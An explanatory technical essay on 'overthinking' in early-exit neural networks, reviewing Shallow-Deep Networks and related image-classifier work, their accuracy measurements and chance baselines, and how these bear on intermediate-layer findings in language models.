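# Network overthinking in early-exit classifiers and its bearing on language models

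## Reading a network's answer before its last layer

*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019) showed that a neural network can classify an image correctly halfway through its computation and then misclassify it at the end. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reported a similar pattern in language models whose prompts contained wrongly labelled examples. Both papers call this "overthinking", although *Shallow-Deep Networks* uses the term for any case in which a network reaches the correct answer before its last layer, whether or not its final answer is also correct. How far the first finding bears on the second depends on how the two kinds of network work and how researchers extract an answer from their middle layers.

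### Layers, classifiers and cost

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, and passes a new list on. The list a layer passes on is its hidden state. After the last layer, a classifier, usually a single small layer, turns the final hidden state into one score for each possible class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, here cat, and its confidence is that probability, 0.67.

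Researchers can attach a small classifier, called an internal classifier, to an intermediate layer of a network and train it to answer from that layer's hidden state. If the network returns this classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers, this is called an early exit.

Early exits are meant to save computation, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Kaya and colleagues calculate that VGG-16, a widely used image network, needs about 2.5 billion FLOPs to classify one picture of 64 by 64 pixels. An ordinary network uses the same amount of computation on every picture, however easy.

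### Image networks and language models

Most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. *Conditional Deep Learning for Energy-Efficient and Enhanced Pattern Recognition* (Panda, Sengupta and Roy, 2015) classifies handwritten digits with one small enough to follow from end to end. The input is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer has six kernels, which are 5-by-5 grids of weights. Each kernel slides across the image, multiplies its weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. This produces a 24-by-24 map of where the kernel's pattern occurs in the image. A pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 window, which shrinks the map to 12 by 12. A second round of convolution and pooling leaves twelve 4-by-4 maps, and the final layer combines those 192 numbers into ten scores, one for each digit. After each round, each number depends on a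 larger patch of the image. Early maps tend to pick out edges and blobs of colour, and later ones respond to more specific shapes.

The usual kind of language model, a transformer, predicts what comes next in a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one hidden state for each token. That state starts as a vector encoding the token and its position, and each layer adds to it. The layer's attention heads bring in information from the same position and earlier ones, each head weighting those positions in its own way, while its feed-forward block works on every position separately. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the state after layer l is h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l), where a(l) and f(l) are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward block. Interpretability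 researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the final layer, an output layer multiplies the last token's state by a matrix and applies softmax, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

A transformer's hidden state is a running sum that keeps the same length from the first layer to the last, so a researcher can apply the model's own output layer to an intermediate state. Halawi and colleagues did this without training anything new. In a convolutional network, the feature maps change in size and number through the network, so the final classifier does not fit the earlier maps and each intermediate layer needs its own classifier.

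Language models can also classify through few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples, or demonstrations, followed by an unfinished one. Halawi and colleagues built a toy task like this with lines of the form "object: label". For example, the prompt might be "tennis: sport", "heron: animal", "beet:", and the correct continuation is "plant/vegetable". The model infers the task from the prompt, without any change to its weights, and the researcher takes the label with the highest probability as its answer. The demonstrations can also be false. If the prompt labels tennis an animal and the heron a vegetable, a model that follows the pattern will label the beet a sport.

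### Early exits before 2019

Internal classifiers began as a training aid. Two 2015 designs, Deeply Supervised Networks and Inception, attached classifiers to middle layers to improve the whole network's accuracy, and their designers discarded these classifiers after training. The idea of keeping them to save computation came at about the same time. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) credits Panda and colleagues with the first early exits added to an already trained network.

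Conditional Deep Learning, the method of Panda and colleagues, leaves the original network unchanged and trains a linear classifier on the output of each convolutional stage. An input stops at the first stage where exactly one label has sufficient confidence. Panda and colleagues kept a classifier only if it saved more computation than it added. Suppose the whole network takes 100 units of computation, a given stage takes 20, and 700 of the 1,000 inputs that reach this stage stop there. The exit saves 700 × 80 = 56,000 units and adds 300 × 20 = 6,000 for the other inputs, so it stays.

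On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adding two classifiers to the deeper, eight-layer network cut the average number of operations per image by a factor of 1.91. Only 1% of ones reached the final layer, compared with 6% of fives. A third classifier lowered the share of all digits reaching the final layer from 5% to 3%, but this saved fewer operations than the classifier required.

Accuracy also rose, from 97.55% to 98.92%. This is early but weak evidence of overthinking, because Panda and colleagues attribute the gain to the small linear classifiers being easier to train well than the full network. If they are right, the gain reflects a poorly trained final layer.

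Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) changed the training in *BranchyNet*, a design they had first presented in 2016. They gave each exit a side branch that could contain its own convolutional layers, and trained the branches and the main network together by minimising a weighted sum of the errors at all exits. They also measured uncertainty over all the classes at once, using entropy, which is the sum of p × log(1/p) over the class probabilities p. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. An input leaves at the first exit where the entropy falls below that exit's threshold.

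With two branches added to AlexNet, an eight-layer network, 65.6% of the test images left at the first exit, 25.2% at the second and 9.2% at the end. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The branched network ran 2.4 times as fast as the original on a graphics processor, and its accuracy rose from 78.38% to 79.19%. A branched 110-layer ResNet ran only 1.9 times as fast as its original. At the thresholds chosen, 44.7% of the images still went through every layer, and accuracy fell from 80.70% to 79.17%.

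Teerapittayanon and colleagues held that early exits help the later ones because each exit keeps the others from overfitting. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, found that an early exit can instead harm the final one. They added a single internal classifier to a ResNet at one of six depths and trained it jointly with the final classifier on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). The final classifier lost up to 7% of its accuracy, and the loss was larger when the added classifier was earlier in the network. They conjecture that the early classifier pushes the early layers towards features that serve it immediately, and that those layers then discard information the later ones need.

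A second difficulty is that early classifiers do badly, regardless of how they affect later ones. To name the object in a picture, a classifier needs coarse features, which summarise large parts of the image, and an ordinary convolutional network produces these only near its end.

The Multi-Scale Dense Network is designed around these two problems. To address the first, it uses dense connections, so each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers instead of only the previous one. If an early layer discards information to suit a nearby classifier, later layers can still get it from the layers before that one. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a DenseNet, an existing design with such connections, the position of the extra classifier barely affected final accuracy. To address the second, every layer computes feature maps at several scales, from fine to coarse. The classifiers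 use only the coarsest maps, while the fine maps carry detail forward to later layers.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the new network reached about 75% accuracy with an average of 1.7 billion FLOPs per image. That was about six percentage points higher than a ResNet using the same number of FLOPs, a large gain at the time.

Later work suggests that the harm from early classifiers is less general. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained jointly with their exits from scratch to networks that were trained and then frozen before the exits were added. When the budget allowed the full computation, joint training lowered the accuracy of a small vision transformer on ImageNet (76.44%, against 78.38% with freezing) but not that of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 (74.17% against 73.79%). These figures can include answers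 from early exits, so they are not directly comparable with the 2017 test, which measured only the final classifier. Freezing lowered accuracy when the budget was small. With a quarter of the full computation, the vision transformer got 10.23% right with frozen layers and 50.10% with joint training.

Kubaty and colleagues recommend training the plain network first and then everything together, and this order came close to the better figure at both ends (49.50% and 78.33%). They list BranchyNet among the frozen designs, but its paper describes the same order, loading the weights of the trained originals and then training all exits jointly. This may partly explain why Teerapittayanon and colleagues saw early branches help where Huang and colleagues saw them hurt.

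Early exits have since spread beyond image networks. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) reviews their use on text.

### The confidence threshold

Most of these systems use some version of the same rule to decide when to stop. The network runs to the first exit and computes the class probabilities there. If the highest probability exceeds a fixed threshold between 0 and 1, the network returns that class and stops. Otherwise, it continues to the next exit and repeats the check. At the last exit, it returns the most probable class regardless of confidence.

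Suppose a network has three exits, which an input reaches after 30%, 60% and 100% of the full computation, and a confidence threshold of 0.8. The confidences below are invented for illustration.

| Image | Exit 1 (30%) | Exit 2 (60%) | Exit 3 (100%) | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in profile | 0.93 | – | – | Exit 1 |
| Horse behind a fence | 0.55 | 0.86 | – | Exit 2 |
| Horse from an odd angle | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.62 | Exit 3 |

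The three images use 63% of the full computation on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the first two stop at exit 1 and the third at exit 2, which reduces the average to 40%. Raising it to 0.95 makes all three run to the end. When no exit passes the threshold, Kaya and colleagues' variant of the rule differs from the others by returning the most confident answer from anywhere in the network, which for the third image is the one from exit 2.

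Designers can choose the exit thresholds to fit a computation budget. Huang and colleagues assume that the same fraction of the images arriving at each exit will leave there. If that fraction is a half, the planned shares for three exits are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the average computation in the example is 49%. They then set each exit's threshold so that roughly its planned share of a held-out set of images leaves there.

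All of this relies on confidence tracking correctness. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and networks with several exits are often poorly calibrated. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a vision transformer with a classifier at every layer processes a plain photograph of a snake. With a threshold of 0.75, the network stops at layer 5 with a wrong label because the early classifiers are too confident. A classifier can also have too little confidence in a right answer. If the first exit had the right label for the horse at the odd angle, the network would still continue because the confidence was only 0.40, and it could return a wrong answer after running every layer.

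## Overthinking in image classifiers: definition and measurements

Kaya and colleagues added classifiers to the middle layers of standard image networks so they could measure how often a network reaches the right label before its last layer and how often it then switches to a wrong one.

### The Shallow-Deep Network

A Shallow-Deep Network (SDN) is an ordinary convolutional network with six internal classifiers added, so it produces seven answers for each image, including the one from its final classifier. Kaya and colleagues place the internal classifiers at the layers where the cumulative FLOPs are closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's total. A classifier's position therefore shows roughly how much computation exiting there saves.

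This placement was new in 2019. An earlier version of the work, *How to Stop Off-the-Shelf Deep Neural Networks from Overthinking* (Kaya and Dumitras, 2018), put a classifier after every few layers, mostly where the feature maps shrink, and skipped the initial layers because their maps are large. Its first classifier on VGG-16 came at 37% of the computation, too late to detect images the network could already classify at 15% or 30%.

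Each internal classifier has two parts. The first is a pooling step that shrinks every feature map to a 4-by-4 grid. Each grid cell mixes the largest value in one window of the map with that window's average, in a proportion the classifier learns in training. If a window contains 0, 0, 0 and 8, the largest value is 8 and the average is 2, so an even mixture gives 5. Kaya and Dumitras chose a mixture because neither max pooling nor average pooling was consistently better by itself.

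The second part is a single linear layer that turns the pooled numbers into one score per class. Pooling keeps this layer small. If an intermediate layer produces 128 maps of 32 by 32 numbers and there are 200 classes, then without pooling the linear layer would need 128 × 1,024 × 200 weights, about 26 million. Pooling each map to 4 by 4 reduces this to 128 × 16 × 200, about 410,000.

The classifiers still make the network larger. In the 2018 version, for images in 100 classes, they increased VGG-16 from 15.3 to 18.2 million weights and ResNet-56 from 0.9 to 2.1 million. They barely changed the computation per image, which stayed at about 0.6 billion FLOPs for VGG-16.

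### Frozen and joint training

Kaya and colleagues train the internal classifiers in two ways. In frozen training, which they call IC-only training, they fix all the weights of a trained network and train only the new classifiers, so the network's final answers don't change. The internal classifiers are weak because the original training optimized only the final answer and did not push the middle layers towards features that a linear layer could use.

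Joint training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors at all the classifiers, as BranchyNet does, but starts from an untrained network. The weights determine which exits training favors. In 2018, Kaya and Dumitras weighted each internal classifier's error by the cube of its relative depth, so a classifier halfway through the network had a weight of 0.125 and one at 90% had 0.73. They found that with equal weights, either the shallow classifiers dominated the deep ones or the reverse.

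Kubaty and colleagues later tested the 2019 weighting on a jointly trained ResNet-50. It lowered accuracy by 3.75 percentage points when the network could use only a quarter of the full computation, and raised it by 0.94 points when the network could use all of it. The weighting thus protects the accuracy of late answers but makes early ones somewhat less accurate.

How an SDN is trained affects what its measurements mean. A frozen SDN shows what a linear classifier can find in an ordinary network trained only to classify at its last layer. Joint training changes the network itself, so a correct early answer may exist only because the network was trained to produce one. Halawi and colleagues also left their language models' weights unchanged, so the frozen results are the closer comparison.

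### What counts as overthinking

Let y be the true label of an image and ŷ(m) the class to which internal classifier m gives the highest probability. The network overthinks on the image if ŷ(m) = y for at least one internal classifier m.

Under this definition, a network can overthink whether or not its final answer is correct. Suppose the picture shows a beaker. The network overthinks if every classifier from the second exit to the end labels it a beaker. It also overthinks if only the first exit labels it a beaker and the final classifier labels it a pill bottle. It does not overthink if only the final classifier answers "beaker", or if no classifier does.

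Kaya and Dumitras took the term "overthinking" from human decision-making, where people spend longer than necessary on an easy decision and sometimes confuse themselves with irrelevant details. Wang and colleagues (2017) had already used it for networks that are too large for easy inputs, but they treated it as a property of the whole network, regardless of what happens inside it. Kaya and Dumitras also distinguish overthinking from overfitting, which makes a network do worse on new images than on its training images. A network can overthink on an image and still classify it correctly.

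Kaya and colleagues distinguish two effects of overthinking, one wasteful and one destructive. The wasteful effect is the computation a network performs after it has reached a correct internal answer. The destructive effect occurs when a correct internal answer turns into a wrong final one. Every destructive case is also wasteful, since the network kept computing after it had reached a correct answer.

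Later writers often use "overthinking" only for the destructive effect. The survey *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (2020) describes it as a correct prediction followed by wrong ones, and Montello and colleagues describe it as a correct early prediction corrupted by noise in deeper layers. In the main example below, the 2019 definition covers 71% of the images and the narrower one covers 16%.

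The definition of overthinking refers to the true label, so a researcher can identify overthinking in a test set, but a deployed network cannot detect it directly. The amount of overthinking a researcher finds also depends on the classifiers they attach. Kubaty and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, froze it and compared exits of different sizes. At a quarter of the full computation, small exits gave 26.35% accuracy and exits with two layers of 2,048 units gave 33.96%. With larger exits, a researcher would probably find that the same network overthinks on more images.

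### VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet

The most detailed measurement in *Shallow-Deep Networks* uses VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. For each test image, Kaya and colleagues recorded the earliest classifier that gave the correct label. The third column of the table shows the shares they reported, and the last two columns are calculated from those shares.

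| Classifier | Computation needed to reach it | Images first correct here | Correct here or earlier | Contribution to average computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 15% | 24% | 24% | 3.6% |
| Exit 2 | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4.5% |
| Exit 3 | 45% | 14% | 53% | 6.3% |
| Exit 4 | 60% | 6% | 59% | 3.6% |
| Exit 5 | 75% | 8% | 67% | 6.0% |
| Exit 6 | 90% | 4% | 71% | 3.6% |
| Final classifier | 100% | 4% | 75% | 4.0% |
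| Never correct | 100% | 25% | – | 25.0% |

The last column gives the size of the wasteful effect. If the network could stop processing each image at its first correct answer, the 24% of images that exit 1 classifies correctly would each use 15% of the full computation, contributing 0.24 × 15% = 3.6% to the average. The contributions of all the rows add up to 56.6%, so the network would save about 43% of its computation. Almost nine-tenths of this saving comes from the first three exits. Images on which the network overthinks are first classified correctly after only 39% of the full computation, on average.

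A perfect stopping rule would save 43% of the computation, but it would need access to the correct labels. A rule with that access could save even more. A quarter of the images run through the entire network without being classified correctly at any exit. Stopping them at exit 1 would not reduce accuracy and would lower the average to about 35% of the full computation.

In 2018, Kaya and Dumitras compared random samples of golden retriever and Persian cat images that the first exit classified correctly with samples that only deeper classifiers got right. The first exit recognised typical pictures but failed on unusual ones, such as those where the animal was partly hidden or far from the camera, which suggests why some images need less computation. Kaya and Dumitras call this failure underthinking. These images need the deeper layers, so a network that always stopped at the first exit would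 use little computation but often be wrong.

### Cumulative accuracy and the lost answers

The fourth column of the table ends at a cumulative accuracy of 75%, the share of images that at least one of the seven classifiers labels correctly. VGG-16's final classifier alone labels 59% correctly. The difference of 16 percentage points is the destructive effect, the share of images that some internal classifier labels correctly but the final classifier gets wrong.

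The subtraction works because the final classifier is one of the seven, so the cumulative accuracy already includes every image it gets right. The rest consists of images that only internal classifiers got right. For example, suppose three classifiers each label the same four images. The first gets images 1 and 2 right, the second gets 2 and 3, and the final one gets 3 and 4. Each classifier has an accuracy of 50%, but the cumulative accuracy is 100%, and images 1 and 2 are the lost answers.

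The VGG-16 results also show how much the two effects overlap. At least one internal classifier is correct on 71% of the images. The final classifier is correct on 59%, including 4% of all images that no internal classifier got right, so 55% of all images have both a correct internal answer and a correct final one. On these, the network only wastes computation. On the other 16% that an internal classifier got right, it also loses the correct answer. Some of the 55% may have lost the correct answer and regained it later, which the definition does not rule out.

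Therefore, 4% of the images are first classified correctly after exit 6, while the final classifier misclassifies 16% that some earlier classifier got right. These figures don't show that the late layers do more harm than good, because no single exit classified all of the 16% correctly. Exit 6 itself may have misclassified most of them.

The 2018 version allows a rough calculation for a single exit. Its first classifier on VGG-16, at 37% of the computation, reached 74% of the original network's 59.0% accuracy, so it classified about 44% of all images correctly. These included 62% of the images that the original network got right, or about 37% of all images. The exit was therefore correct on another 7% of all images that the original network got wrong. Kaya and Dumitras had retrained the network together with its exits, so part of the 7% reflects differences between two networks, but it suggests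 that one exit can account for a good part of the lost answers.

They also found 102 images, out of 10,000 in the validation set, that the first internal classifier got right and all later classifiers, including the original network's final one, got wrong. One of these is the beaker that the final classifier labels a pill bottle. Kaya and Dumitras suspect that such images contain distracting details that only deeper layers pick up.

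Cumulative accuracy counts an input as correct if any exit classifies it correctly, even by luck, so some of the 16 points may not reflect knowledge that the network had and then lost.

### Other networks and datasets

Kaya and colleagues made the same measurements on three other architectures. ResNet-56 has 56 layers, with connections that let information skip some of them. Wide ResNet-32-4 has fewer but much wider layers, and MobileNet is designed for devices with little computing power. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

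The network's full depth was unnecessary for 95% of the images on CIFAR-10, 81% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on Tiny ImageNet. Cumulative accuracy was higher than final accuracy by 4, 13 and 14 points respectively. The paper does not state whether these gaps are averages over the four networks, but they seem to be, since the gap for VGG-16 alone on Tiny ImageNet is 16 points.

The paper reports that the destructive effect accounts for up to 50% of a network's misclassifications, but the abstract omits the "up to". The share is lower for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, which misclassifies 41% of the images. The network had a correct internal answer for 16 of those 41 percentage points, or 39% of its errors. The 50% figure could come from dividing the three gaps by the average error of the four networks. This calculation is approximate because the errors below come from the accuracies that Kaya and Dumitras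 report for the original networks in 2018.

| Dataset | Classes | Cumulative minus final accuracy | Average final error | Errors with a correct internal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 points | 7.7% | about 52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 13 points | 30.6% | about 42% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14 points | 42.0% | about 33% |

The figure of 50% of errors is the top of a range and fits CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three tasks, where the networks make few errors. On the two harder datasets, the networks misclassify more images that an earlier exit got right, but these images make up a smaller share of the errors because many more images are never classified correctly at any exit.

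A separate group later ran a similar measurement. Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Time Waste*, used the same four architectures with frozen training and repeated each experiment three times. They also generalised the destructive effect to every exit with a quantity that they call Hindsight Improvability. For exit m, they take all the images that it misclassifies and calculate the share that at least one earlier exit classified correctly:

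HI(m) = (images wrong at m and right at some earlier exit) / (images wrong at m)

For the final classifier, this is the share of its errors where at least one internal classifier was correct, shown in the last column of the table. A high value at an exit means that the exit could avoid many of its errors if it had the earlier answers and could tell which to trust.

For VGG-16, they report that using the earlier answers properly could raise accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%. The 71.5% matches their result on CIFAR-100, so the 11.4-point gain is close to the 13 points Kaya and colleagues give for that dataset. It would remove 40% of the network's errors (11.4 of 28.5 points).

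The text of *Zero Time Waste* says that over 60% of errors are avoidable, but this does not match the paper's own accuracies. The 60% looks like the share of errors that would remain, since 17.1 of the 28.5 points of error are still there at 82.9% accuracy. The same passage gives 57% for ResNet-56 on Tiny ImageNet. If that figure has the same mistake, the correct one is 43%, which is still above the 33% average in the table.

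The two experiments used different exits. Wołczyk and colleagues placed an exit after every block of the network and gave each one an extra convolutional layer, which makes it more powerful than the 2019 exits. Adding an exit can raise cumulative accuracy but never lower it, so a network with more exits tends to show a larger destructive effect even if nothing else differs. Their VGG-16 result is still useful support because it shows that a loss of this size does not depend on the particular exits or training runs used in 2019.

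### Accuracy at a single exit

Cumulative accuracy is the share of images that at least one exit classifies correctly. Layer accuracy is the share that a single classifier gets right when every image stops there. If later layers mostly turned correct answers into wrong ones, layer accuracy would peak early and then decline. The table compares the best internal classifier with the final one on Tiny ImageNet, using the frozen networks of Kaya and colleagues.

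| Network | Best internal classifier | Final classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.3% | 58.6% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-56 | 50.1% | 53.9% | −3.8 |
| Wide ResNet-32-4 | 54.6% | 60.3% | −5.7 |
| MobileNet | 58.3% | 59.3% | −1.0 |

Of the four networks, only VGG-16 has an internal classifier that is more accurate than its final one, by 0.7 points. Replacing VGG-16's final classifier with its best internal one would therefore recover less than one of the 16 lost points. The lost correct answers are spread over several exits, and each exit that gets some of them right makes other mistakes that the final classifier avoids.

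In 2018, Kaya and Dumitras took partly trained networks and finished training them together with their exits. In 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, the best internal classifier was more accurate than the original network. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, an internal classifier in VGG-16 reached 62.4% accuracy, against 59.0% for the original network. Kaya and Dumitras attribute the improvement to the extra classifiers, which force the middle layers to produce features that separate the classes better. The best internal classifiers were late in the network, at 77% to 97% of the original computation. The gains are therefore mainly evidence that training with exits helps, and they do not show that an ordinary network's accuracy peaks early.

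The layer accuracies matter more than the 75% for the comparison with language models. Halawi and colleagues read every input at the same layer, so their finding that a middle layer can outperform the last one corresponds to a positive number in the last column. That number is small or negative in ordinary image networks.

Layer accuracy can rise with depth even when predictions for many individual images get worse at some layer. In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023), the accuracy of a Multi-Scale Dense Network on CIFAR-100 increases at every exit, and so does the average probability of the correct class. For about 25% of the test images, however, the probability of the correct class falls by at least 0.5 at some exit. That probability must have been at least 0.5 before the fall, so the correct class was ranked first or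 tied for first. The final answer may still be right, because the probability can recover at later exits. For one image, it is about 75% at the second exit, close to zero by the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and close to zero again at the last.

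## Lost correct answers or ordinary disagreement between classifiers?

On 16% of the Tiny ImageNet images, VGG-16's final classifier is wrong although an earlier exit was right. This alone doesn't show that the later layers did harm, because any two classifiers that make different mistakes produce the same pattern, even if they belong to separate networks. These lost correct answers are evidence of harm only if there are more of them than ordinary disagreement would produce, or if overall accuracy falls from one layer to a later one.

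### Union, gains and losses

Layer accuracy is the share of images that one classifier labels correctly, and cumulative accuracy is the share that at least one classifier labels correctly. Even a very weak classifier raises cumulative accuracy if it correctly labels a single image that all the others miss.

Layer accuracy depends on two quantities that pull in opposite directions. For an earlier classifier a and a later classifier b,

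accuracy(b) − accuracy(a) = gains − losses

where the gains are the images that only b gets right and the losses are the images that only a gets right. The cumulative accuracy of the pair is accuracy(b) + losses. The destructive effect therefore counts the losses and leaves out the gains.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), a paper on how predictions change when one model replaces another, gives an example in which the same two accuracies allow very different losses. Model A is right on 90% of inputs and model B on 91%. If B is right wherever A is, there are no losses, the gains are 1 point, and the models disagree on 1% of inputs. If their errors don't overlap, the losses are 9 points, the gains are 10, and the models disagree on 19% of inputs, with at least one of them right on every input.

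Kaya and colleagues' figures for VGG-16 allow the same calculation for its first exit. That exit is right on 24% of the images, and the final classifier gets 3 of those 24 percentage points wrong. The final classifier is right on 59% of the images, so the layers after the first exit lose correct answers on 3% of the images and gain them on 38%.

At the other end of the network, gains and losses nearly cancel. Accuracy falls from 59.3% at exit 6 to 58.6% at the final classifier, so the losses exceed the gains by 0.7 points. The gains are at least 4 points, because 4% of images are classified correctly only by the final classifier, so the losses are at least about 4.7 points. This means that at least 4.7 of the 16 lost points come from images that were still classified correctly after 90% of the computation.

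### What chance would produce

The simplest baseline replaces the six exits with six random guesses. With K classes, the probability that at least one guess is correct is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^6. The table compares this probability with the shares of errors that had a correct internal answer, estimated above from the 2019 gaps and the 2018 accuracies.

| Classes | Errors that six random guesses would recover | Errors with a correct internal answer |
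|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | – |
| 4 | 82% | – |
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 47% | about 52% |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 6% | about 42% |
| 200 (Tiny ImageNet) | 3% | about 33% (VGG-16: 39%) |

Guessing explains very little of the effect with 100 or 200 classes, but it would produce almost all of it with ten. The exits on CIFAR-10 classify most images correctly, so they are not guessing, but cumulative accuracy cannot separate the correct answers they have learned to give from those that guessing would recover. This weakens the most quoted figure, 50% of errors, which applies only to CIFAR-10.

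With two classes, cumulative accuracy can't distinguish lost correct answers from ordinary disagreement between classifiers. If the final answer is wrong, any exit that disagrees with it must be right, so every disagreement on those inputs counts as a lost correct answer. Many text tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, have only two to four classes.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a trained exit beats it even on hard images. If each of the six exits were right on about 8% of the final classifier's errors, independently of the others, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.92^6 = 39% of them, which is the VGG-16 figure. These correct answers would also be spread over the exits much as the real ones are. Of the 41 points of error, Kaya and colleagues found that 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1 points were first classified correctly at exits 1 to 6, respectively. Independent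 exits would give about 3.3 points at the first exit, falling to 2.2 at the sixth.

Another of their counts shows that the exits are not fully independent. Of the roughly 300 images that exit 1 got right and the final classifier got wrong, only 46 were also wrong at every other exit. If the exits were independent, that number would be about 200. Most of these correct answers therefore came up again at a later exit, so they were not isolated lucky guesses.

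This result has two explanations. The exits share layers, so a feature that leads to the right answer at exit 1 can still be available at exit 3. Images also differ in difficulty, and one near the border between two classes may be classified correctly at several exits and incorrectly at others even if no layer does damage. Confidence gives some support to the second explanation. When an internal classifier is right and the final one is wrong, the internal classifier gives the correct class an average probability of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions.

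### A second copy of the network

The fairest baseline would be a second network with the same architecture and training data but a different random initialization. When the second network correctly classifies inputs that the first gets wrong, this is ordinary disagreement, because neither network is an earlier stage of the other. Six exits would have to recover more errors than six separate networks of matching accuracy before the excess could be evidence that later layers lose correct answers. Kaya and colleagues report no such comparison.

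Research on churn, the share of inputs on which two trained models give different answers, suggests that the baseline rate of disagreement could be high. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) says that two networks with the same architecture and data can perform alike while "making very different predictions, and mistakes". Accuracy alone doesn't determine churn. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two error rates and points out that it can also be zero. For two copies of VGG-16 that each get 41% of images wrong, churn could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 82%.

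*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows how much the answer for one image can vary between training runs. Out of about 60,000 runs, 60.7% produced a network that classified a particular test image correctly, and 36.2% produced one that classified another image correctly. The network classified both correctly in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two errors were independent. When errors on different images are nearly independent, the total number of errors changes little from run to run, but which images are misclassified changes a good deal.

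These shares determine the baseline. If a share p of copies gets an image right, whenever one copy gets it wrong, another has a chance p of getting it right. Over a test set, the share of one copy's errors that a second copy recovers is the sum of p(1 − p) over all images, divided by the sum of (1 − p).

An invented example shows what this could mean for the 16 points. Suppose that out of 100 images, every copy of a network gets 42 right and 25 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 33 right. Each copy is 58.5% accurate on average. A second copy recovers about 8 of the first copy's 41.5 errors, and six more copies together recover about 16, which gives the seven copies a cumulative accuracy of just under 75%. These are almost exactly the VGG-16 figures, even though no network in the example has lost a correct answer between its layers.

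Unlike these copies, the real exits all share layers, and most are less accurate than the full network. The published figures also don't show that a third of Tiny ImageNet images are coin flips. Still, the example shows that accuracies of 59% and 75% are not enough to distinguish overthinking from the instability of training. Whether this instability also causes overthinking is a separate question.

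### Monotonicity on average and for each image

*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* defines two kinds of monotonicity. A network is marginally monotone if its average quality never falls from one exit to the next, and conditionally monotone if its quality never falls for any single input. Conditional monotonicity implies marginal monotonicity, but not the reverse. The Multi-Scale Dense Network whose accuracy rose at every exit while its predictions for many single images got worse is marginally but not conditionally monotone.

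If quality is simply whether a prediction is correct, conditional monotonicity requires C(1) to lie inside C(2), C(2) inside C(3), and so on to the final classifier. The union of these sets is then the final classifier's set, so the destructive effect is zero. Voorhout (2022), in *Explaining overthinking in Multi-Scale Dense networks*, observed that the sets are not nested this way in a Multi-Scale Dense Network, and takes this to mean that the exits are somewhat independent despite sharing most of their weights.

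Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that if every exit gave the true probability of each class for each input, all the exits would be identical and only the one that needs the least computation would be worth keeping. A useful set of exits therefore contains exits that are wrong in different ways. Later exits don't have to lose correct answers, since each exit could in principle improve on the previous one for every input, but Kubaty and colleagues note that most early-exit networks improve only on average.

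In their monotonicity paper, Jazbec and colleagues tried two remedies that need no retraining. One returns the most confident answer so far instead of the latest one. The other multiplies together the scores from all the exits reached so far.

In its strict form, the product method assigns a class a 1 at an exit if its score there is above a threshold and a 0 otherwise. A class survives only while it has had a 1 at every exit, and the surviving classes share the probability equally. If four classes survive the first exit, two the second and one the third, the probability of the last survivor goes from 25% to 50% to 100%. The probability of a class that survives to the end cannot fall, because the number of survivors never grows, but other classes have no such guarantee. Accuracy is poor because the method has to choose at random among the survivors.

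The practical version therefore uses the score itself, replaces negative scores with zero, and gives later exits more weight:

p(m, y) ∝ max(f(1, y), 0)^(1/M) × … × max(f(m, y), 0)^(m/M)

Here f(i, y) is the score of class y at exit i and M is the number of exits. For example, suppose a network has two exits and the classes cat, dog and horse. The first exit gives them scores of 9, 1 and −2, and the second gives 2, 3 and 2.5. The second exit alone would classify the picture as "dog". The products are √9 × 2 = 6 for cat, √1 × 3 = 3 for dog and 0 for horse, so the combined answer is "cat" with a probability of 0.67. With these scores, the method keeps the first exit's answer whether or not the picture shows a cat.

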